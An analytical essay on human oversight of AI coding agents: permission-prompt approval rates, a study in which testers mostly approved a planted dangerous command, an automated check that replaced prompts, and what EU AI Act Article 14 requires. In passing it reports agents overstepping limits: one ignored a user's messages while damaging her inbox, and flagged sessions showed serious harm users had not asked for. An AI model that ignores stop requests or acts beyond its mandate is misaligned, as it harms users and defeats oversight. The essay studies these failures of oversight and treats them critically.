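Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. It writes software and runs commands, which are typed instructions that can do anything from listing files to erasing them. By default, it used to ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these permission prompts, and warned that so much clicking leads to approval fatigue.

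Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but only 61 percent of the plans the agent presented for a piece of work. Anthropic thinks the difference suggests that many people click through permission prompts by reflex.

They may well do so, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfectly attentive user who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9 percent, and a user who never read anything would approve 100 percent. Refusals made for other reasons could easily hide that difference. Claude Code's users refused 3 percent, thirty times as many as the attentive user would. If danger is this rare, most of those refusals must have been for something else, such as a harmless command that wasn't what the user wanted.

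The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and a user may reject a plan only because they would rather build the software differently. Someone who read plans and prompts with equal care could still reject far more plans. The 61 percent does show that people don't approve everything the agent proposes.

By June 2026, almost half the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a permission prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. Sixty-two percent had at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Many users evidently decided that the prompts were more trouble than they were worth, which is different from losing concentration. That may be sensible for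 someone working on a disposable copy of a project.

### The planted command

To test whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

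Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue would produce such a fall, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each tester would see the command. If it didn't, the late group might include more people who clicked quickly from the start and so reached fifty prompts sooner.

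Even if fatigue caused the whole drop, it did not cause most of the failures. About 83 percent of testers approved the command early in the session, when they had seen relatively few prompts. Some may not have understood the command. Others may have been used to clicking "approve" in their ordinary work, or assumed that nobody would let them do real damage in a study. Showing fewer prompts would help with fatigue, but people who can't tell what a command does need a plainer description of its consequences.

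The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. In Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment, rewards and feedback roughly doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected. If higher stakes had likewise doubled the share of dangerous commands the testers caught, they would still have missed almost three-quarters. The testers might have done worse if they had not known someone was evaluating them. High stakes don't guarantee attention, since drivers look away from the road even when their lives depend on it.

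Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing many of its product's prompts with an automated check, which stopped 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. The company has a commercial interest in an agent that can work for hours without interruption, and it reports that business customers who use the check complete about 25 percent more code changes. The 13.6 percent figure needs independent replication before it can be applied to programmers in general. It is easier to believe that people miss many planted errors, because researchers have found the same thing with students, pilots and radiologists.

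For example, a programmer who answers 100 prompts a day, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous, would see about 25 dangerous commands in a working year of 250 days. If she approved them at the testers' late-session rate of 95%, she would stop about one. At the early-session rate, she would stop about four.

Reading more carefully is worthwhile for her when the damage from bad commands that it can be expected to prevent outweighs the time it takes. The reading times in the table and the careful reader's 80 percent catch rate are invented.

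| How she treats each prompt | Time per prompt | Dangerous commands caught | Time per day | Worthwhile if a dangerous command would cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glances at it | 5 seconds | 5% | 8 minutes | 28 hours of work |
| Reads it carefully | 30 seconds | 80% | 50 minutes | 10 hours of work |

Glancing takes less time than careful reading but is a worse use of it, because it catches so little. If a bad command would waste an afternoon, neither habit is worth the time and she might as well turn the prompts off. If it could erase a company's customer records, careful reading is easily worth 50 minutes a day. But she would have to stay careful through thousands of harmless prompts, and the study gives little reason to think that many people can.

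### When more delegation is safer

When an automated check approves an agent's actions, people hand over the supervision as well as the task. A person who approves nearly every dangerous command is a poor safeguard, so delegating the supervision too can be safer if the automated check catches more of those commands.

Whether the automated check improves safety depends on how carefully the user was already reviewing the agent's actions. Anthropic concedes in its earlier post that the check is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully, but even a mediocre check is an improvement for people who have turned the prompts off. The company still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

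Requiring a person's approval as well as the check's would have added almost nothing in the study, raising the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers had refused only six of those, or about 5 percent, compared with about 15 percent of the commands that the check caught. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people too, much as doctors working alone did worse on the questions that the medical AI system CORA got wrong. Six is a small number, though, and a person who saw only a few prompts a week might do better.

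Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one group, that group will look safer than it is. Users also chose their own settings, and those who chose the automated check may have been doing different work.

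An agent that doesn't have to wait for approval can also do more, so it has more chances to do damage. In the study, 86 percent of the dangerous commands got past the testers and 11 percent got past the check. If agents working under the check attempted about eight times as many dangerous commands, about as many would get through. A programmer who clicks "approve" without reading is at least at the computer. Yue noticed within minutes that something was wrong, but someone who leaves an agent running overnight may not find out until morning.

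A shared automated check creates another risk, because everyone who uses it has the same blind spot. Two inattentive people will often miss different things, but an attack that gets past the check once may work on thousands of users. OpenAI's staff put too much trust in one technical barrier before the July break-in. Whoever runs a shared check therefore has to keep testing it, including with attacks its designers have never seen.

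Some safeguards work even if no person or program spots the bad command. A backup reduces the loss, and an agent that works on a copy can't damage the original. Read-only access would have protected Yue's inbox without her having to read any prompts. But these limits also prevent the agent from doing some of the things people want it for, such as sending or deleting email, which the owner then has to do.

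### What the law means by human oversight

Lawmakers often respond to the risks of AI by requiring a person to supervise it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is a prominent example. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

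Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but a few days beforehand the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives August 2028 as the end of the main roll-out. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

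The article would probably not have helped Yue even if it had been in force, because a personal email assistant is not normally a high-risk system under the Act. A programming agent is not normally one either, unless someone uses it for one of the listed purposes.

For the systems it does cover, awareness of automation bias is a weak protection. Reminders to verify did not help Skitka's students, and the doctors in Pakistan followed wrong advice despite their training. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, for example, but the employer decides how many cases a clerk must clear in a day. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce, and it is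 difficult to see how an inspector would establish that somebody had remained aware.

The 2026 amendments also relaxed a related duty. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, and now they only have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge.

Beyond awareness, Article 14 requires that people be able to halt the system with a "stop" button or similar control that leaves it in a safe state. Yue had no such control on her phone, only a chat window, and the agent ignored her messages. For systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Adding a second crew member did not help in Skitka's experiment, but a second person who checks alone may be more useful than one who sits beside the first. Governments can waive the two-person rule in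 policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match there could lead to someone's arrest.

Apart from this rule on identification, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. It requires oversight that suits the risks and the system's autonomy, and it allows providers to build some of the measures into the system. These can include automated checks, provided that people can still understand, override and stop what the system does. A stricter law requiring a human click for every action would encourage the habit that Anthropic measured, even though it might sound safer.

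"Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," the researcher Johannes Walter said in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. All 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study oversaw an AI agent that needed their approval for every action, and 910 approved the dangerous command. To check whether oversight works, a regulator could require companies to run similar tests, with planted errors that do no harm if approved, and to report how many their staff catch. Companies would also have to report how often staff refuse harmless actions, because a person who rejected everything would catch every planted error.
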